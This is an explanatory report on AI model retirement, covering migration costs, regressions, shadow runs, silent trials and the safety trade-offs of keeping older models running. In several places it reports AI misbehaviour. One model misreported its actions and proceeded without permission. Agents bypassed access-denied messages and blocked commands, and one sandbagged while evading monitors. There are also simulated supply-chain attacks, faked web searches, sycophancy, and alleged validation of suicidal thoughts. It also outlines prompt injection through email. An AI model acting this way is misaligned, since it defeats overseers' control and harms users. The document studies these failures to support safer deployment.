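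The extra time may have helped less than it could have partly because nobody knew how long it would last. In August Altman had tied GPT-4o's future to usage, which gave its users a reason to keep using it but no date to prepare for. The Americans who put off buying converter boxes in 2009 at least knew when analog television would end. A six-month extension with an announced end date might have worked better for people who had work to move.

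More time could even have made parting harder for people who were attached to the model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first reactions in different languages, focuses on the period before such attachment spreads, when regulators can still control how these models behave. After that, people who feel they are losing someone resist every change.

In November 2026, OpenAI again set a retirement date for an older model, GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, while rolling out GPT-6.2. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the older model consider the new one inferior.

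### Two models with the same score

Businesses that build software on a model usually care more about whether it still does their task than about its personality. Suppose an insurer tests an old and a new model on 1,000 claims. Both sort 900 correctly, but the new model fails on 45 of the claims that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 855 | 45 |
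| **Old model wrong** | 45 | 55 |

The 45 regressions don't show up in the overall score because the new model also fixes 45 of the old model's mistakes. The regressions make up 4.5% of all claims, near the low end of the regression rates that Yu and colleagues measured across upgrades.

A new model with the same score as the old one can still leave the insurer worse off. Suppose the staff have learned where the old model goes wrong, perhaps on handwritten dates, and catch 90 of its 100 errors by checking those claims, so ten reach customers. After the upgrade, the staff still catch nine tenths of the 55 familiar errors, but they have no reason to check the 45 new ones. About 50 errors reach customers, five times as many as before. The staff can learn the new pattern, but only after somebody notices it.

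Regressions can also affect how a model behaves while it does a task. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy but had got worse in other ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. A test that scored only the finished work could have missed both problems.

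### The work of moving

Good figures for how long a migration takes are hard to find, but developers' instructions show some of what it involves. Customers had 29 days to move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash. They had to change how they control the model's reasoning time and how their programs let it use other software, and stop using some settings. They could also no longer write the start of the model's answer for it. Google's *Gemini migration guide* tells customers to test whether the new model can handle their traffic and, if results get worse, to rewrite prompts or fine-tune the model until it matches the old one.

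Google Cloud also has shorter instructions for customers who have run out of time: change the model's name, test the most important features and deploy. That gets an application working again, but less important features will go live untested and may have regressions.

A new model can cause problems even when its answers are just as good. Google charges the same price per token, the small unit of text that models read and write, for Gemini 4 Argon and its replacement, Carbon. But Carbon can use more tokens to reason about complex tasks, so the same job can cost more and take longer. Google therefore advises customers to check how long their programs wait for an answer before timing out.

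Customers who have fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on their own examples, may lose that training. OpenAI scheduled the removal of fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for October 23, 2026, and recommended ordinary models as replacements. From January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new training on its self-service platform, so some will have to get the same results from prompts alone. OpenAI also planned to close its Evals platform, where customers could test models on their own tasks, on November 30, 11 days before GPT-5 and o3 leave the API. OpenAI suggests another testing tool, but anyone who relied on Evals had to move their tests as well as their application.

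In *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a thread on a Google forum, a developer about to launch an application on Gemini 2.0 Flash reports learning that the model would be withdrawn in two months. The developer had chosen it for its low price and feared having to pay many times more. Someone replied that this kind of withdrawal is standard and that an expensive model isn't necessary. Both points may be right, but the developer still had to test another model before launching.

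The replacement model may not last long either. OpenAI recommends that API customers leaving GPT-5 move to GPT-5.6, which it is already retiring from ChatGPT. API customers should get separate notice, but a company that took most of a year to move could soon have to start again.

### Studies that nobody can repeat

Researchers also need old models to check earlier findings. If a study found that a certain model gave poor medical advice, another team can check the result only by testing the same model. Testing a newer model would show whether the problem persists, but not whether the first study was right. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models cuts off researchers who are mid-study or want to compare old models with new ones.

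OpenAI's shutdown list for October 23, 2026 includes versions of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and o1, which many published studies used. The loss to researchers is greater for the GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT during 2025. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to include the model's improvements in a dated API snapshot, but Wu found that it had not. Outside researchers therefore can't run new tests on the version that #keep4o users were defending, although many questions about it, such as whether it was warmer than its successors, are still open.

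Developers are also removing settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Researchers often set it to zero so that repeated runs differ less. Google deprecated it in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the October version of its API. Even a team willing to repeat an experiment on a newer model may be unable to use the original settings.

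Wu's own study has this weakness, since checking how GPT-4o mini sorted the posts requires GPT-4o mini. Published weights or a stored copy that researchers could use on request would avoid the problem. Neither requires the developer to offer the old model to everybody.

### Going back after a bad update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to fall back on an older model. An April 25 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI began returning users to the previous version on April 28, which took about a day. Wu counts the episode among the changes that made GPT-4o's history contentious well before its retirement.

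The rollback was quick because OpenAI had been running the previous version only days earlier and users noticed the flattery almost at once. Subtler faults can last longer. OpenAI took 25 days to correct its accidental cut to GPT-5.2's reasoning time, which was much harder for users to notice than a model praising bad ideas.

That correction is one of the closest things to a public rollback in 2026. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Users stayed on the models they had, so no rollback was needed.

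A law requiring OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available would not have protected anyone in April 2025. The good and bad versions were both called GPT-4o, so the model was available the whole time, but users couldn't choose between versions. Having a recent copy that OpenAI could quickly put back into service helped. A mandate aimed at this kind of failure would have to cover individual versions, including updates a developer makes without changing the model's name.

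### Access, notice or a stored copy

People who had built work around GPT-4o were harmed in August 2025 because they lost it overnight. Most of them probably needed a few months with both models and a firm end date, which a proper notice period usually provides.

Software companies need part of the notice period to fall after they switch models. Suppose a customer of Anthropic gets 60 days' notice and spends 50 of them testing a new model. If a fault appears two weeks after the switch, the old model is already gone. A notice period long enough for testing may therefore be too short for a rollback. The problem is worse when Google redirects requests for an old model to a new one on the day of the announcement, because customers cannot compare the two beforehand or go back afterwards.

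Only permanent access, not a temporary extension, could have prevented the loss felt by people who saw GPT-4o as a companion, and GPT-4o's safety problems were a reason not to offer permanent access. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* advises users to remember that the company has usually begun retiring models after about a year, and acknowledges that its suggestions can only partly replace a particular model. That warning would probably help more when people start using a model than when they are about to lose it.

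## How much can a parallel run reveal about a new AI system?

A shadow run can show within days or weeks whether a new AI system makes common mistakes more often than the old one. Comparing rare, serious errors can take millions of requests, which only large services receive. Even then, mistakes that both systems make tend to go unnoticed, and the run doesn't show what would have happened if people had acted on the new system's answers.

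### The steps of a shadow run

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to read 200 patient messages a day and mark the ones that need an urgent reply. The developer is about to retire the model, and the hospital wants to try out the replacement first.

The hospital sends every message to both models. Staff act only on the old model's answer, but the software logs both. Cloud companies sell tools for this. Amazon's AWS, for example, can copy live requests to a new version of a model while returning only the current version's responses to the application.

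The hospital then looks for messages that the two models marked differently. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes Diffy, a tool created at Twitter, which sends each request to the old and new code and reports where the responses differ. A nurse reads each disputed message and judges which answer was right, preferably without knowing which model gave which.

Finally, it helps to write down before the run starts how staff will decide whether to switch. If they check the results every morning and stop on the first day that the new model looks significantly worse, they will raise false alarms much more often than the test's stated false-alarm rate.

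A shadow run usually comes after tests on stored examples and before a release to a small share of users. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) puts it there because live traffic varies in ways that a fixed set of test prompts doesn't. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment with embodied agents, which are AI systems that control a machine such as a robot. Of the regressions that testers caught before activating an upgrade, 60% appeared in an isolated test environment and 40% appeared only in the shadow stage. One type of fault, unstable retrying, never appeared in isolation because it depended on live timing. The split probably depends on which faults the experiment included.

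Real inputs also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the material from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

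### Why only the disagreements tell the models apart

The hospital receives about 6,000 messages a month. Suppose the models agree on 5,900 of them. Each message is either urgent or not, so on those 5,900 the models are both right or both wrong. The hospital therefore needs to check only the other 100 to find out which model made fewer mistakes, and by how many. If the new model was right on 60 of them and the old one on 40, the new model made 20 fewer mistakes.

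All the regressions are also among the 100. But the 5,900 messages on which the models agreed could include 50 urgent ones that both marked as routine. The hospital could then be sure that the new model is better than the old one without knowing whether it is good enough. To find out, staff also need to read a random sample of the 5,900.

Comparing written answers is harder. Two models rarely word a summary the same way, and most of the differences don't matter. A model may also answer the same question differently on different days, so running the old model twice on the same inputs would show how much disagreement arises by chance.

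### How many cases does it take?

If a model's true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A run of n cases without a serious error therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted how long children would stay at a London hospital. It ran silently for six months, on 1,052 admissions. Even if a model made no serious errors in that many cases, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1 in 350.

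Comparing two models takes more cases. Suppose the old model makes a serious error once in 100,000 requests and the new one twice, and that they rarely fail on the same request. Then about three in every 100,000 requests will produce a disagreement involving a serious error, and the new model will be at fault in two of them. If the models were equally good, each would be at fault in half of these disagreements, so the hospital needs enough of them to tell a two-to-one split from an even one.

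Two conventional standards determine how many disagreements this takes. A significance level of 5% means that two equally good models would produce a false alarm in 5% of runs. A power of 80% means that a real difference of this size would show up in 80% of runs. These correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

((1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) ÷ (⅔ − ½))² ≈ 68

The new model would be wrong in about 45 of those 68 disagreements, and the old one in the other 23. With three disagreements per 100,000 requests, collecting 68 takes about 2.3 million requests. The hospital would need fewer requests if errors were more common, as the table shows for a new model that always fails twice as often as the old one.

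| Serious errors, old and new model | Requests needed | At a million a day | At 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 in 100 | 2,300 | 3 minutes | 11 days |
| 1 and 2 in 1,000 | 23,000 | 33 minutes | 16 weeks |
| 1 and 2 in 10,000 | 230,000 | 5½ hours | 3 years |
| 1 and 2 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | Under 3 days | 31 years |

The hospital can therefore find out whether the new model is worse at something it gets wrong once in 100 messages. For errors that occur once in 100,000 messages, the run would have to last far longer than any developer keeps a model available. A hundred similar hospitals could compare the models on these rarer errors in about four months by pooling their results, and a large developer could do it in a few days.

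### Someone has to judge the answers

The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise the 68 serious disagreements among 2.3 million requests, which may cost much more than running the models. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians took a median of five minutes per case to check patient records for missed diagnoses, and two physicians reading the same case agreed only 81.9% of the time. If just 1% of the 2.3 million pairs of answers needed review, the work would take about 1,900 hours at that speed, or roughly a year of one physician's working time. A second reader for each case would double that.

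AI models can do some of the first reading. Marks and colleagues estimated that, with the models' help, physicians could have read for 12 hours instead of 24 and still found at least 80% of the missed diagnoses. However, the researchers set the cut-offs and measured the time saved on the same cases, so the saving would probably be smaller on new ones. When the models answered only yes or no, they found between 5.6% and 85.7% of the missed diagnoses, depending on the model and the group of patients. These models were available by March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

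A company can measure how often its automatic grader is wrong and allow for that. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) did this at Verint, a software company that had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service handling 5.3 million chats a month. They tested candidate replacements on stored questions instead of live traffic. Three people judged 146 answers, and the team compared their verdicts with those of several automatic graders. On Verint's own test questions, the best grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also 38% of the wrong ones.

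After correcting for these mistakes, they estimated that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, one of the replacements they chose, had a correct-answer rate 4.9 percentage points higher than the old model's, with a 90% interval from 0.2 to 10.1. This is reasonable evidence that the replacement handles ordinary questions at least as well, but it reveals almost nothing about an error that happens once in 100,000 chats.

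### Silent trials in medicine

Medical researchers call a shadow run a silent trial because the doctors treating the patients don't see the model's predictions. Silent trials are one way to gather local evidence on how well medical AI performs and whether it is fair and safe. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe the lack of such evidence as a major gap.

Silent trials, in which a model runs but clinicians don't see its predictions, still seem to be fairly rare in published research. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of medical AI after its development and found only 18 that met their criteria. Some were silent trials, and others introduced the model in stages. Most of the 18 came from rich countries, and many concerned radiology. The reviewers left out unpublished reports, so hospitals may be running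 more silent trials than the review suggests. In several of the studies, a model that had done well on past data did worse on new patients or in other hospitals.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Researchers scored it by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in its first silent trial. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all changed. They corrected for this before any doctor had relied on the faulty version, and the model then scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

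That trial had no older AI model to compare with. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Four American health systems had switched to the new version but kept calculating the old version's scores in the background. Both versions scored patients every 15 minutes. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits, and data collection lasted from two months at one health system to over 17 at another.

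The new version was better at all four. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With each version's alarm level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Sepsis occurred in about 3% of visits, so the study had thousands of cases, enough to show which version was better. A hospital could never collect enough cases to make the same comparison for an error that happens once in 100,000 cases.

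The comparison may still have favoured the new version, because that was the one sending alerts. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered antibiotics and tests for infection. An alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders, and could then be counted as correct because of them. Recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which makes a large bias less likely. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. In an ordinary shadow run, where the old model sends the alerts, the same bias would favour the old model.

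Even an unbiased silent trial usually measures intermediate results rather than patients' health. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (2026) compared the antibiotics chosen by an AI model and by doctors for 493 hospital admissions. The model followed the study's prescribing rules more closely than the doctors did, but according to the paper, this does not show that patients would have done better. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials for measuring intermediate results and, where possible, randomised trials for measuring the effect on patients.

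### When both models make the same mistake

Shared mistakes matter because different models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

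Later studies also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems and found that every model failed the same 17, or about 5%.

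How much this weakens the old model as a check depends on how strongly the two models' errors correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for true-or-false questions. If the models' error rates are p and q and the correlation between their errors is r, the share of cases in which both are wrong is:

pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

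Suppose the old model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 messages and the new one on 50.

| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Only the new model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 31 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 44 | 6 |

If the two models' errors were unrelated, the old model would disagree with the new one on 45 of the new model's 50 mistakes. If the errors had a correlation of 0.4, it would disagree on only 19. Chen measured a correlation of about 0.4 between models of the same family on a hard test, and an old model and its replacement usually belong to the same family. When a question has more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong but give different answers, so some of the other 31 mistakes would still show up as disagreements.

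Shared errors make it harder to find out whether the new model is safe, but they can make it quicker to find out whether it is worse than the old one. Suppose the new model repeated every serious error of the old one and added just as many of its own. Six disagreements would then be enough for a statistically significant result, because the new model would be at fault in all of them. The comparison would take about 600,000 requests on average instead of 2.3 million. But the old model would be a poor fallback, because it would often fail on the same requests as the new one.

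Using a second model from another company probably helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs of open models judging whether claims were true. In one version of their test, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. An AI judge that reviews the disagreements has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

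Some shared errors can be detected without a human judge. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do this, they share an error. This check catches only contradictions, so two models that consistently say 61 is larger would pass it.

### Replaying old conversations

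A developer can also do a shadow run on saved conversations instead of live ones. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI removed the old model's last answer from ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write another. AI graders then counted how often the new answers fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After release, the researchers measured the same rates in real use to check how well the shadow run had predicted them. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

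The replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. For types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But when the researchers forecast exact rates for GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this gap to differences between the replay software and the real service, and say they have fixed what was probably the main one.

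Williams and colleagues estimated that they could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 3 in 100,000. They might therefore miss a new type of error as rare as the one in the hospital example, which occurred at a rate of 2 in 100,000. Their data also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API, so a hospital that connects its own software to the model would still have to test its own messages.

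### Agents change what happens next

Replaying a conversation works best when the model only writes an answer. An AI agent also takes actions, such as sending emails, editing files or making bookings, and each action changes the situation it faces next.

Suppose a clinic tests a new appointment agent in a shadow run. A patient asks to come later in the day, and the old agent moves the appointment to Thursday afternoon. The new one would have offered Tuesday evening. The patient replies that Thursday is fine, and from then on the new agent is responding to a conversation it would not have had. Nobody will find out whether the patient would have accepted Tuesday. If the clinic let both agents act, the patient would end up with two appointments.

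Small differences between agents add up quickly. If two agents choose the same action 95% of the time, they have less than an 8% chance of still being on the same path after 50 steps. Williams and colleagues note that an agent's task can involve hundreds of steps.

They tried to get around this by having another AI model simulate the results of the new agent's actions. Their test used about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time and examples of past results. An AI judge was then given a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When the simulator didn't have those aids, the judge was wrong only 11.6% of the time.

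Simulation is promising for programming because a computer can run the code to show the result. Patients and customers can't be copied for testing, and a simulation can look realistic but be wrong about what would have happened. Testers most need to know the result when the new agent acts very differently from the original session, but the session is also least useful in those cases.

### New users, new habits and rare attacks

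A silent run also can't show how people respond to a model's advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) studied an AI adviser that clinicians were already using in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found harmful advice in 115, and in 67 of those the advice ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the adviser helped clinicians remove all of the risk in their first notes. A silent run could have revealed the harmful advice, but not how often clinicians would follow it or how many of their own mistakes they would correct with the adviser's help.

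Users may also bring different work to a better model. If only the new model can handle legal contracts, the shadow run will contain few of them, because few people will have been sending them to the old one. The shadow run also leaves out the effects of long use. Its log would include a single flattering answer, but not how months of flattery might change what a user believes or decides.

Rare misuse is even harder to catch. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A run of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require 30 million. Attackers also write their prompts to fool the model that answers them, which during a shadow run is still the old one. Anyone who later finds a weakness in the new model can use it thousands of times in a day. As with the banks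 that ran two risk calculations side by side, a parallel run in a quiet year may reveal little about how a system would perform in a crisis. Developers therefore need people to attack the new model deliberately before release, and then a staged release to see how real users behave.

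## When does keeping an older AI system running raise risk?

Keeping an old model available is most dangerous when it has a serious fault that its replacement has fixed. Bereaved families have claimed in court that GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users campaigned to keep, had a serious fault. But newer models aren't safer in every way, and a developer can often make an old one safer without switching it off.

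### Is the older model less safe?

Developers publish many of their safety comparisons in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, both models did office work such as handling email and sales records. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, so that a careless agent might leak private data or make an unapproved payment.

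| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes in office work, with no rule about asking first | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the rule that users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or bypassed a command that a safety check had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

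The rule about asking first specifies when the model must stop and get the user's approval. Adding it to the instructions for Sol, the older model, cut harmful outcomes by 10.8 percentage points. Replacing Sol with Astra then cut them by only another 5 points. A defender of parallel running could fairly argue that better instructions for the old model reduced harmful outcomes more than replacing it did.

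These percentages come from tests that OpenAI designed to be difficult, so they are much higher than the rates in ordinary use. OpenAI was also comparing a product it was about to launch with one it was about to replace. When it replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, which are closer to normal work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside tester, reported in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on.

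Astra seems to misbehave less often than Sol in most tests, but it is also harder to monitor, so people may find its misbehaviour harder to notice. OpenAI checks for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

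Knowing about an older model's faults protects nobody unless someone acts on them, and attackers may have learned about them too. People often defend older models as better understood, but this may mean only that their faults have had time to come to light. The defense is partly true for Sol, because its written reasoning reveals more, and it is also true for staff who have learned which answers to double-check.

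### GPT-4o: what is alleged and what is established

GPT-4o's admirers valued its warmth, while critics thought it agreed with people far too readily. Some admirers disliked its successors partly because OpenAI had added guardrails that discouraged close relationships with the chatbot (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that GPT-4o made him dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). Fortune (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety.

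Other families have made similar claims. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The court found that the cases raised common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. A federal judge has also let a suit over a murder-suicide proceed, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it duplicated another suit over the same deaths, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Both rulings were procedural and didn't decide who is right.

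GPT-4o could be dangerously flattering, and OpenAI withdrew an update for that reason in April 2025. OpenAI has also acknowledged "moments when our systems did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". No ruling described here establishes that GPT-4o caused a death.

An older version may also be an unsafe fallback. Raine died two weeks before the flattering update of April 25, so that update can't have contributed to his death. The version OpenAI restored a few days after the update was probably close to the one he had been using. If his parents are right, the rollback returned users to a model that was already dangerous.

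The number of lawsuits is a poor way to compare models, because an older model has had more users and more time to attract suits. Many suits are also about the company's wider conduct. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims echo earlier ones against Meta.

### Was GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o?

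The best direct comparison comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 answers for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The reduction was 42% for emotional reliance and 39% for other serious mental health problems, such as psychosis. The experts agreed on only 71% to 77% of the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the reductions are large enough to take seriously.

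The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found the opposite. It sent both models 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Futurism reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them and GPT-4o to 52. If the two models were equally safe and the answers independent, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 15% of the time. According to DIGIT, GPT-5 also encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

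OpenAI replied that it had made improvements in early October 2025 that the CCDH had not tested. These improvements appear large in OpenAI's own tests. On a difficult set of mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 27% of the time and the October version 92%. For emotional reliance, the score rose from about 51% to 98%, according to a later OpenAI addendum. Both studies may therefore be right about the versions they tested.

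This complicates the case for retiring GPT-4o as soon as GPT-5 arrived. OpenAI claimed at the time that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. But people who switched in August got a version that OpenAI later scored at 27%, and they had no way to know that a much better one was two months away.

While GPT-4o stayed in the menu, OpenAI could also reduce the risk by switching sensitive messages to a safer model. This protects people only if the software detects the danger, which is least likely when someone hints at a plan over several weeks without stating it.

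Withdrawal has a similar weakness. By February 2026, some users were trying to build their own versions of GPT-4o by training them on answers they got from the original through the API. These copies would have GPT-4o's manner but lack ChatGPT's switching system and other safeguards.

### Two models give attackers a choice

If a company offers two models, someone planning a crime can use whichever refuses less often. Anthropic tested several OpenAI models in 2025 and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than expected to help with clearly harmful requests, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. In those tests, the models had instructions that encouraged them to comply.

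Internet encryption had a similar problem, known as a downgrade attack. A browser and a website have to agree on a version of the encryption rules when they connect. Browsers kept supporting SSL 3.0, which dates from 1996, long after better versions existed, because some old servers couldn't use anything newer. If a modern connection failed, the browser tried again with an older version.

In 2014 three Google researchers showed how to exploit this with an attack they named POODLE. An attacker who controlled the network, perhaps in a café, could make the modern connections fail. The browser and the website would then fall back to SSL 3.0, although both supported a newer protocol, and the attacker could use a known flaw in SSL 3.0 to steal login details. Browser makers soon dropped SSL 3.0.

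DROWN, an attack another group published in 2016, was worse in one respect, because it worked even when the victims didn't use the old version. If a server still accepted the even older SSL 2.0 and used the same secret key for all connections, an attacker could exploit SSL 2.0 to read other people's modern connections. The researchers estimated that a third of secure web servers were vulnerable.

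AI agents could have the same weakness when an old and a new one can access the same data. If a company lets both Sol and Astra read its customer email, an attacker can send a message with hidden instructions to forward private files, which is known as prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Sol in 27.0% of cases, compared with 8.5% for Astra. With both agents running, the attacker needs to fool only one, so a customer who has dealt only with Astra can lose data because of Sol. The chance that at least one agent is fooled is about 33% if their failures are unrelated, and closer to 27% if they tend to fall for the same tricks.

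The gap between the two models may be smaller in practice. Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held before Astra's release, so attackers had no chance to adapt to it. OpenAI similarly says it expected older models to do worse on its own tests of harmful requests because it had designed the prompts to defeat them.

An old model also usually gives a criminal less help. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded at 39% of hard hacking challenges in the company's tests and Sol at 17%. An older model that refuses less often is therefore not necessarily more dangerous if it can also do less.

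A developer can also make the old model harder to misuse by putting the same filters around both models and limiting the old one to existing customers, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. Businesses can stop the old agent from reaching data it no longer needs, and they should be careful about automatic fallbacks. Software that sends a request to the old model whenever the new one refuses repeats the browser's mistake, because an attacker can cause a refusal.

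### Double work and misplaced trust

Parallel running can also lead the people who operate both systems to make mistakes. *The Perceived Ease of Use and Perceived Usefulness* is an interview study of staff at a hospital that used paper and electronic records together. It reports that clinicians who wrote a note on the computer still had to print it and put it in the paper chart, so some used the electronic tool only when they thought it was worth the extra effort. If staff choose differently from one patient to the next, a colleague has to look in two places and may miss something.

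This burden isn't inevitable. In a shadow run, the extra work falls mainly on the people who review the disagreements.

Switching also has risks. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a systematic review, describes a health system where reports of problems with children's medication rose fivefold around the switch, then returned to normal within about three months. Some of the rise may have come from staff reporting more carefully. A larger study in the review found no link between changing systems and harm to Medicare patients.

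A backup can also make people less attentive. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described in 1999, people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid did not flag. People without the aid did better at the same monitoring task.

The same thing could happen in the hospital from the last chapter of evidence, where the new model made 50 mistakes and the old one disagreed with 19 of them. Suppose nurses working alone would catch 30 of the 50. With the old model running, they would catch all 19 mistakes it disagreed with and, if they stayed equally alert, about 19 of the other 31, for a total of 38. But they may check less if they assume that agreement means the answer is right. If they caught fewer than 11 of those 31, patients would be less safe than with the new model alone. The share they catch would have to fall by over 40% for that to happen,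 so a second opinion probably helps unless nurses become much less careful when the models agree.

### Delay can withhold a safer system

When the replacement is much safer, each month spent on the old system adds avoidable risk. *The impact of transition to a digital hospital on medication errors* followed two Australian wards that moved from a paper-based hospital to a digital one. Before the move, 52.8% of medication orders contained at least one error, compared with 15.7% afterwards. At those rates, a six-month delay on a ward that writes 1,000 orders a month would mean about 2,200 more orders with errors.

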